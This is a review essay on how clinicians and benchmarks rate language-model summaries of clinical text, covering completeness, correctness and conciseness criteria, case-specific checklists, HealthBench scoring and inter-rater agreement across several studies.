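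The averages make the letters look better than they were, since 36 of the 50 had gaps in content. Many of the gaps were omitted normal findings, such as that a patient with memory problems still knew the date and place. A neurologist may need that information, but readers can easily overlook its absence in a fluent letter. Rattananan wrote the rubric and was the only rater, so there is no measure of agreement between raters. The rubric favored letters of 300 to 400 words, and 94% fell outside that range, but the prompt had asked only for a "concise yet complete" letter.

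*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026) reports on a much larger panel, in which 31 clinicians assessed GPT-4o's summaries of 30 Dutch discharge letters for the Framework and Implementation of AI Tools project (FRAIT) in Belgium. The letters were altered versions of real ones and probably tidier than everyday hospital letters. For each summary, the clinicians answered 61 yes-or-no questions about layout and 33 about content, then gave an overall rating from 1 to 4.

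"Layout" here is narrower than "structure" in the German rubric. The questions were about whether the summary had the headings, bullet points and sections specified in the prompt. A summary could pass them all and still put its facts in an unhelpful order. Language had no separate score.

The clinicians answered yes to 88% of the layout questions and 78% of the content questions. The most common fault in content was missing information (16% of answers), followed by irrelevant detail (5%) and fabrication (3%). Medication was the weakest section, with 68% of content answers positive and 8% reporting a fabrication. Most of those fabrications concerned whether a drug had been started, stopped or changed. In one case, vitamin D was on the admission list but not on the discharge list, and the model labelled it "unchanged". Clinicians disagreed about whether this was a fabrication. They also disagreed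 about what the prompt meant by "temporary medication", so some of the low scores are due as much to an unclear prompt as to a bad summary.

Content predicted the overall rating, but layout didn't. If the regression was the usual logistic kind, a ten-point rise in the percentage of positive content answers roughly doubled the odds of a higher overall rating. One model wrote all the summaries from one prompt, so layout varied little, which may partly explain why it had no effect. The clinicians also answered 33 questions about each summary's content before rating it overall. In the earlier experiment with crowd workers, looking for specific errors made people give those errors more weight in an overall score.

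Like the German study, FRAIT has agreement figures that seem to conflict. The median kappa between two clinicians was 0.36, but the ICC for all the questions together was 0.945. Averaging seems to explain nearly all of the difference, which Deschepper attributes partly to the large share of yes answers. If 0.945 is the reliability of the 31 clinicians' average rating, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.36 for one clinician, the same as the median kappa. For content alone, the formula converts an ICC of 0.908 to 0.24, which is also the kappa across the whole panel for judging an item correct.

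Lopsided answers affect the ICC for layout in the concluding section of the summaries. Although 98% of the layout answers there were yes and raters agreed unanimously on the typical question, the ICC was 0.654, the lowest of any section.

The overall rating had an ICC of 0.776, which is good on Koo and Li's scale. The same formula gives about 0.10 for a single clinician. These summaries may have been too similar for anyone to rank reliably, but a hospital that asked one clinician for an overall rating of each would learn very little about which were better.

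## Clinical summaries rated on completeness, correctness and conciseness

Clinicians in the FRAIT project answered 94 yes-or-no questions about each summary, but many evaluators of clinical summaries use just three criteria: completeness, correctness and conciseness. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) asked ten physicians one question about each criterion. Later teams kept the criteria but changed how raters scored them.

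### Three questions about a pair of summaries

Van Veen and colleagues at Stanford University first compared eight language models using automatic measures. They chose GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, and filled its prompt with worked examples. Five radiologists judged summaries of radiology reports, while five hospital physicians judged patients' messages condensed into a single question and lists of medical problems drawn from intensive care notes. Each task had 100 inputs. For each input, the raters saw one summary by GPT-4 and one by a medical expert, unlabelled and in random order.

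The completeness question was "Which summary more completely captures important information?" The correctness question was "Which summary includes less false information?" and the conciseness question was "Which summary contains less non-important information?" Raters answered on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and the researchers converted the answers to scores from −10 (the expert's summary is much better) to 10 (the model's is much better).

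For example, GPT-4's problem list for one patient included eosinophilia, an excess of one type of white blood cell, although the share of those cells in the note was 0.0%. The list had other false entries and left out several real problems. Its average scores were −5 for completeness, −7 for correctness and −3 for conciseness.

Overall, the physicians preferred the model's summary in 36% of their answers and the expert's in 19%, and called the other 45% a tie. These percentages appear to pool the questions on completeness, correctness and conciseness. A physician who found GPT-4's summary more complete but wordier would have given it one win and one loss. The physicians were not asked which summary they would rather use.

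The separate scores are more informative. The table gives the average score for each task, with the intraclass correlation (ICC) in parentheses.

| Task | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 2.8 (0.45) | 1.7 (0.58) | 0.0 (0.48) |
| Patients' questions | 1.6 (0.67) | 0.6 (0.31) | 0.6 (0.21) |
| Progress notes | 2.6 (0.77) | 0.4 (0.74) | 0.6 (0.42) |
| All three | 2.3 (0.63) | 0.8 (0.56) | 0.4 (0.38) |

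GPT-4's advantage over the experts was mostly in completeness, where its lead averaged about half a step on the five-point scale. Its summaries were about as long as the experts', so the advantage didn't come from writing more. GPT-4 had no advantage in conciseness on radiology reports, possibly because the prompt for that task asked only for "minimal text", while the prompts for the other two tasks set a limit, such as 15 words.

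### How far the physicians agreed

The ICCs measure the reliability of the five physicians' average rating. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the overall figures correspond to single-physician ICCs of about 0.25 for completeness, 0.20 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. Raters can evidently disagree about which of two texts is better even when they compare them side by side.

Physicians disagreed partly because some called ties more readily than others. On patients' questions, one physician rated all 100 pairs equal on both correctness and conciseness, while another favored the model by about two points on each. The summaries were around 15 tokens (words or parts of words) long, so the two texts in a pair may have differed little.

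All ten physicians were co-authors of the study, and they still guessed who had written a summary despite being blinded. One noticed an invented urinary tract infection and assumed that the model had made it up, but it was the expert's error.

Van Veen and colleagues also checked whether automatic measures could replace the physicians. The four measures they used compare words, meanings or medical concepts in the model's summary with those in the expert's. The measures' scores had correlations of only about 0.2 with the physicians' answers.

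An automatic measure of this kind scores how similar a summary is to the expert's, so it can't reward a summary for being better. The researchers therefore ignored which summary the physicians preferred and used only the strength of the preference. This made the test more lenient, because a high correlation would have shown only that the measures could detect a difference between two summaries, which is easier than choosing the better one. The measures could barely detect a difference.

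### Did the model outperform the experts?

The study appeared in a journal in February 2024. Bednarczyk and colleagues begin their review of 30 summarization studies by saying that a careful analysis of the study's design and evaluation calls its main claim into question. They then criticize the field as a whole rather than examining this experiment point by point, and some of their objections fit it better than others.

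The objection about narrow tasks applies well here. Seventeen of the 30 studies summarized radiology reports, and 15 used public records from the same American hospital's intensive care units. Bednarczyk and colleagues ask whether clinical need or available data drives the research, and they consider the need to automate the conclusions of radiology reports debatable. The Stanford team took its progress notes from those public records and acknowledges that notes elsewhere may be structured differently. Its task with the longest inputs averaged only about 1,000 tokens per input, while a discharge summary may have to draw on weeks of notes from several departments.

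The objection about sample size is weaker here because five physicians judged every pair, and every physician's average for completeness favored the model on every task. The Stanford team used 100 documents for each task, while the review cites advice to test at least 130 when evaluating clinical decision support. More documents would mainly have helped to estimate how often rare errors occur.

The Stanford study also avoided some common faults. The physicians worked blind, and the researchers published figures for agreement. The physicians also graded the harm that the worse summary in a pair might cause, and Bednarczyk and colleagues acknowledge that this made the study the only one of the 30 to analyze risks to patient safety.

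The main weakness of these studies is that few tested clinical utility. The Stanford physicians never used the summaries to care for patients. They compared pairs of summaries, which can't establish whether either one was good enough to use.

Another problem is that the experts hadn't written their summaries for this comparison. The radiologists had written theirs during routine care, and some of these summaries referred to earlier scans that neither GPT-4 nor the physicians could see. The researchers told the physicians to disregard such phrases. But experts who know a patient may add other facts too, and the researchers counted new information as a hallucination if it couldn't be inferred from the input. By that definition, experts hallucinated in 12% of samples and GPT-4 in 5%. Some of the experts' hallucinations may have been true. Others were plainly mistakes, and the experts also made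 errors such as confusing left with right.

The results therefore support a narrower claim than the title's. In 2023, physicians preferred GPT-4's short summaries somewhat more often than the experts' summaries already in these datasets, mainly because GPT-4's were more complete. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a checklist for reporting summarization studies, also accepts that models match experts on specific tasks, and it cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these results no longer show what current models can do, but researchers still use the three criteria.

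### From comparisons to scores

Two studies from the University Medical Centre Groningen, in the Netherlands, used absolute ratings from 1 to 5 instead of comparisons. In the first, *Quality and efficiency of integrating customised large language model-generated summaries* (Schoonbeek, Workum and colleagues, 2025), 42 physicians wrote summaries of 50 patient records, and a language model built into the hospital's record system summarized the same records. Ten other physicians then rated both versions without knowing their source.

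The model's and physicians' summaries did not differ significantly in completeness or correctness, but the model's were rated less concise (3.0 against 3.5). The overall scores were 3.4 for the model and 3.3 for the physicians, and 57% of evaluators preferred the model's summaries. Evaluators trusted the two sets of summaries to a similar degree. Physicians took an average of seven minutes to write a summary and the model took 15.7 seconds, not including the time someone would need to check the model's summary.

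Schoonbeek and colleagues report an ICC of 0.975. If this describes the average of all ten evaluators' ratings, a single evaluator would have a reliability of about 0.80, more than three times the Stanford figure for completeness. Absolute ratings may have brought out larger differences between texts, but pooling different criteria could also produce an ICC this high.

The second study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), used 292 discharge summaries that physicians had completed during one week in April 2025. GPT-4o, running inside the record system, wrote its own version of each from the patient's notes, and nobody edited these versions. The researchers excluded six cases in which the tool failed to produce a summary, so those failures don't count against its scores.

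Two clinicians from a pool of eight rated each pair. They worked from written definitions adapted from the Stanford questions and had no training session. A complete summary included all clinically relevant events and decisions, a correct one was accurate and factually consistent, and a concise one was clear and focused, without unnecessary detail or repetition. The researchers averaged the two clinicians' scores and added the results for the three criteria to get a total from 3 to 15.

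| Criterion | Model's median | Physicians' median |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Correctness | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Conciseness | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Total | 14.0 | 14.0 |

The clinicians couldn't consult the patient's record. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors often read discharge summaries without it too. That justifies asking clinicians whether they would trust a summary, but not asking them whether it is correct. If the model's summary includes an invented but plausible drug dose, a clinician without the record can catch it only if it conflicts with the rest of the text, the other summary in the pair, or ordinary practice.

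The clinicians were told to watch for hallucinations and found none. Under these conditions, this is weak evidence that the summaries contained none, and the FRAIT clinicians did report some in summaries by the same model.

Omissions were easier to see, because a clinician could notice that one summary mentioned a treatment plan and the other didn't. The side-by-side layout probably exposed more gaps in the model's summaries, which averaged 124 words against 204 for the physicians'. An omission in both versions would still have been hard to spot.

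For total scores, Gwet's AC2 was 0.87 for the model's summaries and 0.85 for the physicians'. As with the German discharge letters, these figures may mostly reflect how many texts scored near the top. For the physicians' completeness scores, the published AC2 is 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 0.96. The interval is probably a copying error, because it excludes the estimate and is identical to the interval for correctness.

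### How the totals came out equal

As in Kara and Işık's study, a total lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another, so a summary can make up for missing content by being brief. A summary that omits the follow-up plan might score 3 for completeness and 5 for both correctness and conciseness. One that includes everything but repeats itself might get the same total (5, 5 and 3), even though a reader can still find the plan in it by skimming.

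The published percentages suggest that something like this happened across the whole sample. They give the share of pairs in which each version scored higher. (Pairs only half a point apart seem to count as equal.)

| Criterion | Model higher | Equal | Physician higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.4% | 88.4% | 8.2% |
| Correctness | 0.7% | 97.6% | 1.7% |
| Conciseness | 7.9% | 89.4% | 2.7% |

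The model lost about as many pairs on completeness as it won on conciseness, and the total weighted the two criteria equally. If completeness had counted double, the physicians would probably have scored higher overall than the model.

A team could also raise its model's conciseness score by making it write less, and the total might not reveal the cost in completeness.

The median describes a typical summary well, but it doesn't show how bad the worst ones are or how many there are, and a hospital needs to know both. The median of 292 scores depends only on the middle two, so it would still be 14 if the worst 145 summaries had all received the lowest possible total of 3.

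Mehri and colleagues examined the 20 model summaries (6.8%) that scored 2 or less for completeness. Ten left out parts of the clinical course, nine left out the management plan, and five left out the diagnosis. A summary that scores 2 for completeness can still total 12 out of 15 if it gets full marks for correctness and conciseness.

The results by department also suggest the range of scores. In neurology, for example, the median total was 14, and the published interval runs from 9 to 15. These intervals are almost certainly full ranges, although they are labelled as covering the middle half of the scores. If the labels were right, a quarter of the summaries in nearly every department would have scored 12 or less, and the lower quartile for the whole sample could hardly have been 13.

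### Equal totals, unequal trust

The clinicians also answered yes or no to "Would you trust this discharge summary for routine clinical use?" Their answers did differ between the two sets of summaries.

| Clinicians who trusted the summary | Physician-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 279 (95.5%) | 249 (85.3%) |
| One of the two | 13 (4.5%) | 34 (11.6%) |
| Neither | 0 | 9 (3.1%) |

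When each clinician's answer is counted separately, clinicians refused to trust a physician's summary 13 times and the model's 52 times. The median totals alone do not show this difference.

Whether both clinicians refused the same summary is more informative than the percentages. The physicians' summaries received only 13 refusals, so two clinicians would rarely refuse the same one by chance, and none were refused twice. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated from the table, is about −0.02, so these refusals could be individual clinicians' quirks. The model's summaries received 52 refusals. Chance would produce about two double refusals, but there were nine, which gives an alpha of about 0.28. So at least some of the distrust was a response to something both clinicians noticed.

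It's less clear what they noticed. Missing content is the most obvious possibility, since the model's summaries scored lower on completeness. But Mehri and colleagues suggest that clinicians may recognize a language model's style and trust it less, even when they haven't been told the source. Length could also have revealed the source, because the model's summaries all had between 68 and 176 words, while the physicians' had between 40 and 966.

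The earlier Groningen study suggests that style isn't the whole explanation, because clinicians there usually recognized the model's summaries but trusted them about as much as the physicians'. Comparing each summary's trust answers with its completeness scores would help settle the question. If clinicians distrusted summaries with full marks for completeness, style would be the more likely cause.

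A yes-or-no question about trust doesn't define what a clinician should require before saying yes, and a clinician can trust a fluent summary without noticing an error in it. But unlike a sum of scores, the question lets one serious fault decide the answer. A clinician can give a summary 5s for correctness and conciseness and still refuse to use it because the treatment plan is missing.

Groningen discharged 1,065 patients that week. If the 292 cases were typical and neither clinician would trust 3.1% of the model's summaries, the model would produce about 33 unusable summaries a week. The cases may not have been typical, since they came from the minority of patients who already had a finished letter.

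In routine use, Groningen's physicians must review and edit the model's text before it becomes part of a discharge summary. The ratings of unedited text therefore show how much the reviewing physicians have to catch, and don't measure the quality of the final summaries. *Phase 1 Implementation of LLM-generated Discharge Summaries showing high Adoption* (Nadalini, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-week pilot in which 21 residents and four physician assistants generated 379 drafts.

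### A point off for each flaw

In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) used the same three criteria to rate summaries of published research. Ten specialists each wrote a 200- to 300-word answer to a clinical question, such as how to treat cluster headache. Three models (Anthropic's Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1) searched the medical literature and answered the same questions. Each specialist then judged the four answers to each of five questions they hadn't answered themselves, without knowing who or which model had written them.

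Every answer started with 10 points on each criterion and lost one for each flaw. Answers lost points for correctness if they misread studies or fabricated content or citations. They lost points for completeness if they omitted concepts or key references or made incomplete statements, and for conciseness if they were too long, included unnecessary information or repeated themselves. The specialists rated usefulness separately, on a scale from 1 to 10, with no list of deductions.

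| Written by | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

Deductions show which kinds of flaw lowered a score. The specialists' answers and Sonnet's were almost equal on correctness, but they seem to have lost points for different reasons. Specialists lost an average of 0.18 points for misreading studies. If the deductions add up to the total points lost, Sonnet lost about 0.58 for the same flaw, while the specialists lost more for fabricated content or citations. Fabrication is surprising in experts' answers, but some of these deductions may have been for opinions without a reference, which several reviewers noticed and some valued.

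An unweighted deduction for errors is still a crude measure because it treats every flaw as equally serious, and longer answers have more opportunities for error.

The specialists and the three models differed much more clearly in usefulness than on the three criteria. The specialists led Sonnet by an average of 0.16 points across the criteria but by 0.80 on usefulness. GPT-4o scored below Llama on correctness but above it on usefulness. The specialists' answers were also ranked first in 26 of 50 rankings, about twice as often as expected by chance with four answers.

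Lozano's team found no statistically significant difference between the specialists and Sonnet on any of the four scores, though usefulness came close (p = 0.057). Their test treated the two sets of scores as independent, even though the same reviewers judged both answers to the same questions. A paired test would have accounted for differences in reviewer harshness and question difficulty, and might well have given a clearer result.

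The reviewers' comments help explain what the criteria missed. Some AI answers gave doses that researchers had tested in trials but that doctors don't use, such as 120 mg of the migraine drug atogepant. Reporting such a trial accurately is not a factual error, but it could mislead a doctor looking for a dose. Reviewers also cared whether an answer cited the major trials and guidelines, and whether it interpreted the evidence or just listed findings.

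Usefulness scores could also reflect a preference for human authors, because reviewers identified the specialist's answer 64% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But they didn't always favor the answer they believed was human. One reviewer who correctly identified the specialist's answer thought GPT-4o's might be more useful because it gave dose ranges.

The specialists were also unusually strong competition. They averaged about 22 years' experience and knew that colleagues would judge their work, whereas the physicians in the second Groningen study were writing ordinary discharge summaries during a working week. The models' worse results against the specialists don't mean that the models wrote worse text.

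### The same criteria in four forms

The names of the criteria barely changed across the four studies, but the raters' task did.

| | Van Veen and colleagues | Schoonbeek and colleagues | Mehri and colleagues | Lozano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Which summary captures important information more completely | How complete the summary is | Includes all clinically relevant events and decisions | Deductions for missing concepts or key references and for incomplete statements |
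| Correctness | Which summary has less false information | How correct the summary is | Accurate and factually consistent | Deductions for fabrications and misread studies |
| Conciseness | Which summary has less unimportant information | How concise the summary is | Clear and focused, with no unnecessary detail or repetition | Deductions for length, unnecessary information and repetition |
| Scale | Five points, from one summary to the other | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | 10, minus 1 for each flaw |
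| Combined result | Share of answers favoring each side | Overall score | Sum from 3 to 15 | None |
| Separate judgement | None | Preference and trust | Trust, yes or no | Usefulness from 1 to 10, and a ranking |

The definition of conciseness changed most. At Stanford it covered only whether a summary included unimportant information, so a muddled summary with no padding could do well. The second Groningen study's definition also covered clarity, so a clinician could mark that summary down. Lozano's team penalized length itself, which can disadvantage a summary even if everything in it matters.

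The results on conciseness also conflict. At Stanford, GPT-4 was slightly more concise than the experts. In Groningen, the model was less concise than physicians in the first study and more concise in the second. Sonnet tied with the headache specialists. These results can all be right, because the models had different instructions and the people they were compared with wrote different kinds of text. Conciseness depends heavily on the length requested, so it is hard to treat as a fixed trait of a model.

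The ASCO Post's *LLMs produce comparable complete pathology report summaries* describes a comparison in which six open models summarized 94 patients' pathology reports, and the summaries were rated on completeness, correctness and conciseness. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, by Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026), emergency physicians instead rated accuracy, completeness and clinical utility. Those summaries were single sentences, so there was little reason to score conciseness.

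A South Korean emergency department study used all three criteria and added clinical utility as a fourth. According to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, notes written with a model's help scored higher on every criterion than notes written by hand. On a scale from 1 to 5, the gain was 0.20 points for completeness, 0.18 for correctness, 0.12 for conciseness and 0.32 for clinical utility. As with the headache answers, the direct question about usefulness showed a larger difference than any of the three criteria.

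## Checklists written for each case

The headache specialists who took off a point for each missing concept had to decide for themselves what was missing. A rubric written for a single case lists the required content in advance. The rater of a clinical note, for example, checks whether it mentions the penicillin allergy, the three-day headache and the plan to repeat a blood test. The Pyramid method used similar lists for news stories, but it drew them from several people's summaries, while a clinical checklist usually comes from one clinician who has studied the case.

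### Every fact in a ten-minute consultation

Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) tried case-specific checklists in *Consultation Checklists*, using them to evaluate notes that a model had written from recordings of British primary care consultations. In an earlier study, clinicians had listened to each recording and listed the note's errors and omissions. They often disagreed because they had no fixed standard for what counted as a fact.

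Under the new protocol, one clinician listens to the recording and writes down every fact discussed, even irrelevant ones such as the death of a pet. A fact is critical if leaving it out could lead to a wrong diagnosis or treatment, and the rest are non-critical or irrelevant. Listing the facts from a ten-minute consultation takes about an hour and produces 56 items on average.

Other clinicians then mark each item on the list as present in the note or absent, which gives recall (items present divided by items listed). They also check each statement in the note against the list and mark it as correct or incorrect, which gives precision (correct statements divided by all statements).

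Three clinicians rated 20 notes this way. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for their individual verdicts and for the number of omissions or errors they counted in each note.

| Judgement | Individual verdicts | Counts | Counts in the earlier study, without checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present or absent | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| Correct or incorrect | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Importance | 0.52 | – | – |

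The rise in agreement from 0.37 to 0.97 exaggerates the benefit of checklists. The two studies used different notes and different numbers of raters, and counts are easy to agree on. Every rater tends to find more items missing when the checklist is long, and two raters can each count five omissions without picking the same five. The 0.74 agreement on individual verdicts is a better guide, though still well above the 0.3 to 0.5 that Savkov and colleagues cite as typical for generated text.

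That figure leaves out disagreement about the checklist itself, because a single clinician wrote each one. In a pilot, two clinicians made separate lists for the same ten mock consultations. About 94% of the first clinician's items also appeared on the second's lists, but only 78% of the second's appeared on the first's, because the second recorded more detail. They also disagreed about importance. In a consultation about a swollen elbow, both noted that the patient first noticed the problem in the shower, but one marked this as critical and the other as irrelevant.

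After rating each note, the three clinicians listened to the recording and could change their verdicts on the note's statements. They changed 106 verdicts (3.9%), 90 of them from incorrect to correct. Most of the mistakes caused by the checklists were therefore true statements marked incorrect, probably because the checklist had left out a detail that the note included.

### Completeness and conciseness as fractions

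*DOCLENS* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) starts from a clinician's reference note and uses language models to list and check claims. GPT-4 splits the reference into single claims. Completeness (claim recall) and conciseness (claim precision) are then calculated as the same fractions as in the worked example near the start, with the reference's claims as the important facts.

This definition of conciseness does not distinguish padding from fabrication, since a true fact that the clinician left out lowers the score as much as an invented one. Xie and colleagues therefore check separately whether the source conversation supports each statement. They do not score fluency or coherence, arguing that neither directly affects treatment.

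One example shows how much depends on the checking. The reference contains three claims about a physical examination: the lungs are clear with no wheezes or similar sounds, a heart murmur is unchanged at grade 2/6, and the abdomen has no masses or tenderness. A generated note written in full sentences mentions clear lungs, the unchanged murmur and an abdomen without tenderness. A bulleted note mentions clear lungs without wheezes, the murmur's grade and no tenderness.

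| Checked by | Note in sentences | Bulleted note |
|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 67% | 33% |
| GPT-4 | 67% | 33% |
| Mistral | 33% | 100% |

Mistral, a small open model, didn't infer that clear lungs have no wheezes. It also gave the bulleted note full credit for claims the note only half supported. For example, the note mentioned the murmur but omitted the word "unchanged".

The experts' scores also depend on how GPT-4 divided the facts. If it had split each of the three claims in two, the note in sentences would support five of the six claims and the bulleted note would support four. The scores would be 83% and 67%, and the gap between them would be half as large, even though neither note had changed.

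Five medical experts helped test the method on pairs of notes that different automatic measures ranked differently. Where GPT-4's completeness scores conflicted with a word-overlap measure, GPT-4's correlated with the experts' scores at 0.79 for examination findings and 0.73 for assessments and plans. The word-overlap measure's correlations were 0.33 and −0.39. But the experts worked from the same list of claims as GPT-4, so the test shows that GPT-4 can apply a list much as experts would and provides little evidence about whether the list contains the right claims.

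### Points for and against in HealthBench

An answer to a health question has no source text to itemize, so someone has to decide what a good answer would contain. OpenAI had doctors do this for HealthBench, a test it released in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 realistic conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar test in Chinese, reports that the HealthBench doctors wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

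Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Positive points reward something the answer should do, and negative points penalize something it should not. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. As HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains, the score compares the points for criteria met with the maximum possible:

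score = points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points

For example, suppose a patient who is allergic to penicillin asks what to take for a sore throat. A physician might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Takes the allergy into account | 10 |
| Explains when to seek urgent care | 8 |
| Asks how long the symptoms have lasted | 5 |
| Uses plain language | 2 |
| Recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin | −10 |

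The maximum score is 25. An answer that does everything right except mention urgent care scores 17/25, or 68%. One that ignores the allergy but meets the other positive criteria scores 15/25, or 60%. If it also recommends amoxicillin, its score drops to 5/25, or 20%. An answer that recommends amoxicillin in plain language and meets no other criterion scores −8/25, or −32%.

The penalty works only because the physician thought of amoxicillin. Without that line, the answer that recommends it would keep its 60%.

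### How often physicians agreed that an answer met a criterion

OpenAI also published 60,896 yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. Usually two physicians judged each pair of answer and criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since 77% of all the judgements were "met", they would agree in about 65% of cases by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore about 0.36, half of what Savkov's clinicians achieved when they marked facts as present or absent.

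The physicians' judgements cover only 34 criteria that each apply to many conversations, not the tens of thousands that were each written for a single conversation, so they don't show how much physicians disagree about case-specific criteria. Three language models classified the wording of the shared criteria and labelled about 70% of them as value judgements. Physicians would probably agree more often on whether an answer names a certain drug, but that can't be tested with these data.

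Differences between physicians explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so harsh and lenient graders were not the main problem. The conversations mattered more. Physicians split in 28% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, compared with 13% where it was clear. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This suggests that adding missing details to a case would improve agreement more than avoiding medically contested topics, though the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

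Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that much of the limit on agreement is structural. Their data can't fully support this, because no physician graded the same case twice, so a careless slip looks the same as a lasting difference of opinion.

GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. On a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, the model scored 0.71, while agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme of the conversation.

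### Newer checklists and current scores

The choice of items can change a HealthBench score more than the choice of model. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 32% on the full test, 89% on a version limited to the 34 shared criteria, and 0% on 1,000 conversations selected for difficulty. GPT-5 with extended reasoning scored 67%, 96% and 46% on the same three tests.

Scores also depend on the grader. *MeditronFO* (2026) scored one of OpenAI's open models with Gemma-4-31B as the grader instead of GPT-4.1. The model's score was 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's own figure on the full test and 11.6 points higher on the difficult conversations, but 6.4 points lower on the shared criteria. Differences in how the two teams ran the model may explain part of these gaps.

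Several teams built new checklists in 2026. ClinConsensus has 2,500 cases with exactly 30 criteria each. For *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), clinicians derived weighted criteria from an ideal answer. *WHBench* (2026) instead applies one 23-item rubric to every question about women's health. An answer gains 6 points for passing the main safety item and loses 5 for failing it, but it can lose only 1 on one formatting item. Totals run from −58 to 92 before conversion to a percentage, so an answer with zero points gets 39%, compared with 0% on HealthBench.

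OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' queries, according to *InclusionMed* (2026). It adjusts scores for length, as RoSE did to offset the advantage of longer summaries. When it came out in April, physicians scored 43.7 and ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Physicians may have scored lower partly because they tend to write briefly. In WHBench, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500.

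In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave these length-adjusted scores:

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and graded their answers with GPT-5.4. The figure for Astra may be wrong. Later that month, OpenAI reported in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it had revised Astra's HealthBench results because of a misconfiguration.

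### Three rubrics for every Hyperscribe case

*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) uses checklists to compare seven versions of Hyperscribe, a program that turns audio of medical appointments into entries in the patient's electronic record. Hyperscribe's maker, Canvas Medical, funded the work and employs or contracts with four of the authors.

The study used 823 cases, 736 from real appointments and 87 invented. For each case, two clinicians from a pool of 20 wrote separate rubrics, making 1,646 in total, and OpenAI's o3 model wrote a third. A typical rubric had five criteria, far fewer than the 56 items on a consultation checklist. Two of the five had to be general, covering overall completeness and whether the note avoided repeating what was already in the chart, which left about three specific to the case.

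Each criterion begins with "Reward for" and has a positive weight. A note can earn partial credit, from 0 to 1, and the score is the weighted average:

score = 100 × sum of (weight × credit) / sum of weights

With weights of 5, 3 and 2 and credits of 1, 0.5 and 0, a note scores 100 × 6.5/10 = 65%.

A language model assigned all the credits. The clinicians judged notes directly only before writing their criteria, when they picked the best and worst of three to five notes. The study therefore tests the choice of criteria more than human rating. It can show whether two clinicians' rubrics rank notes in the same order when one model applies both, but not whether two clinicians would give the same credits.

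Shah and colleagues accepted a rubric only if the clinician's favorite note scored higher than the worst one in every comparison across three scoring runs. Accepted rubrics separated the two notes by a median of 82.9%. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the clinicians had both notes in front of them when they wrote the criteria, and the researchers discarded rubrics that failed. Only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics passed, so in nearly half of the attempts, a model applying a clinician's criteria could not reliably reproduce that clinician's own preference. Some pairs of notes may have been too similar, and one clinician described looking for "a distinction without meaningful difference".

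Each version of Hyperscribe then wrote ten notes per case, and each of the three rubrics was used to rank them. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.55 means that two rubrics order about 78% of pairs the same way, and 0.42 means about 71%.

| Version | Median score | Tau between two clinicians' rubrics | Tau between a clinician's rubric and o3's |
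|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Revised prompts | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Structured output | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Detection by section | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Newer models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Model switching to cut costs | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

For the first four versions, clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other than with o3's. This difference disappeared after newer models raised the median score to about 95%.

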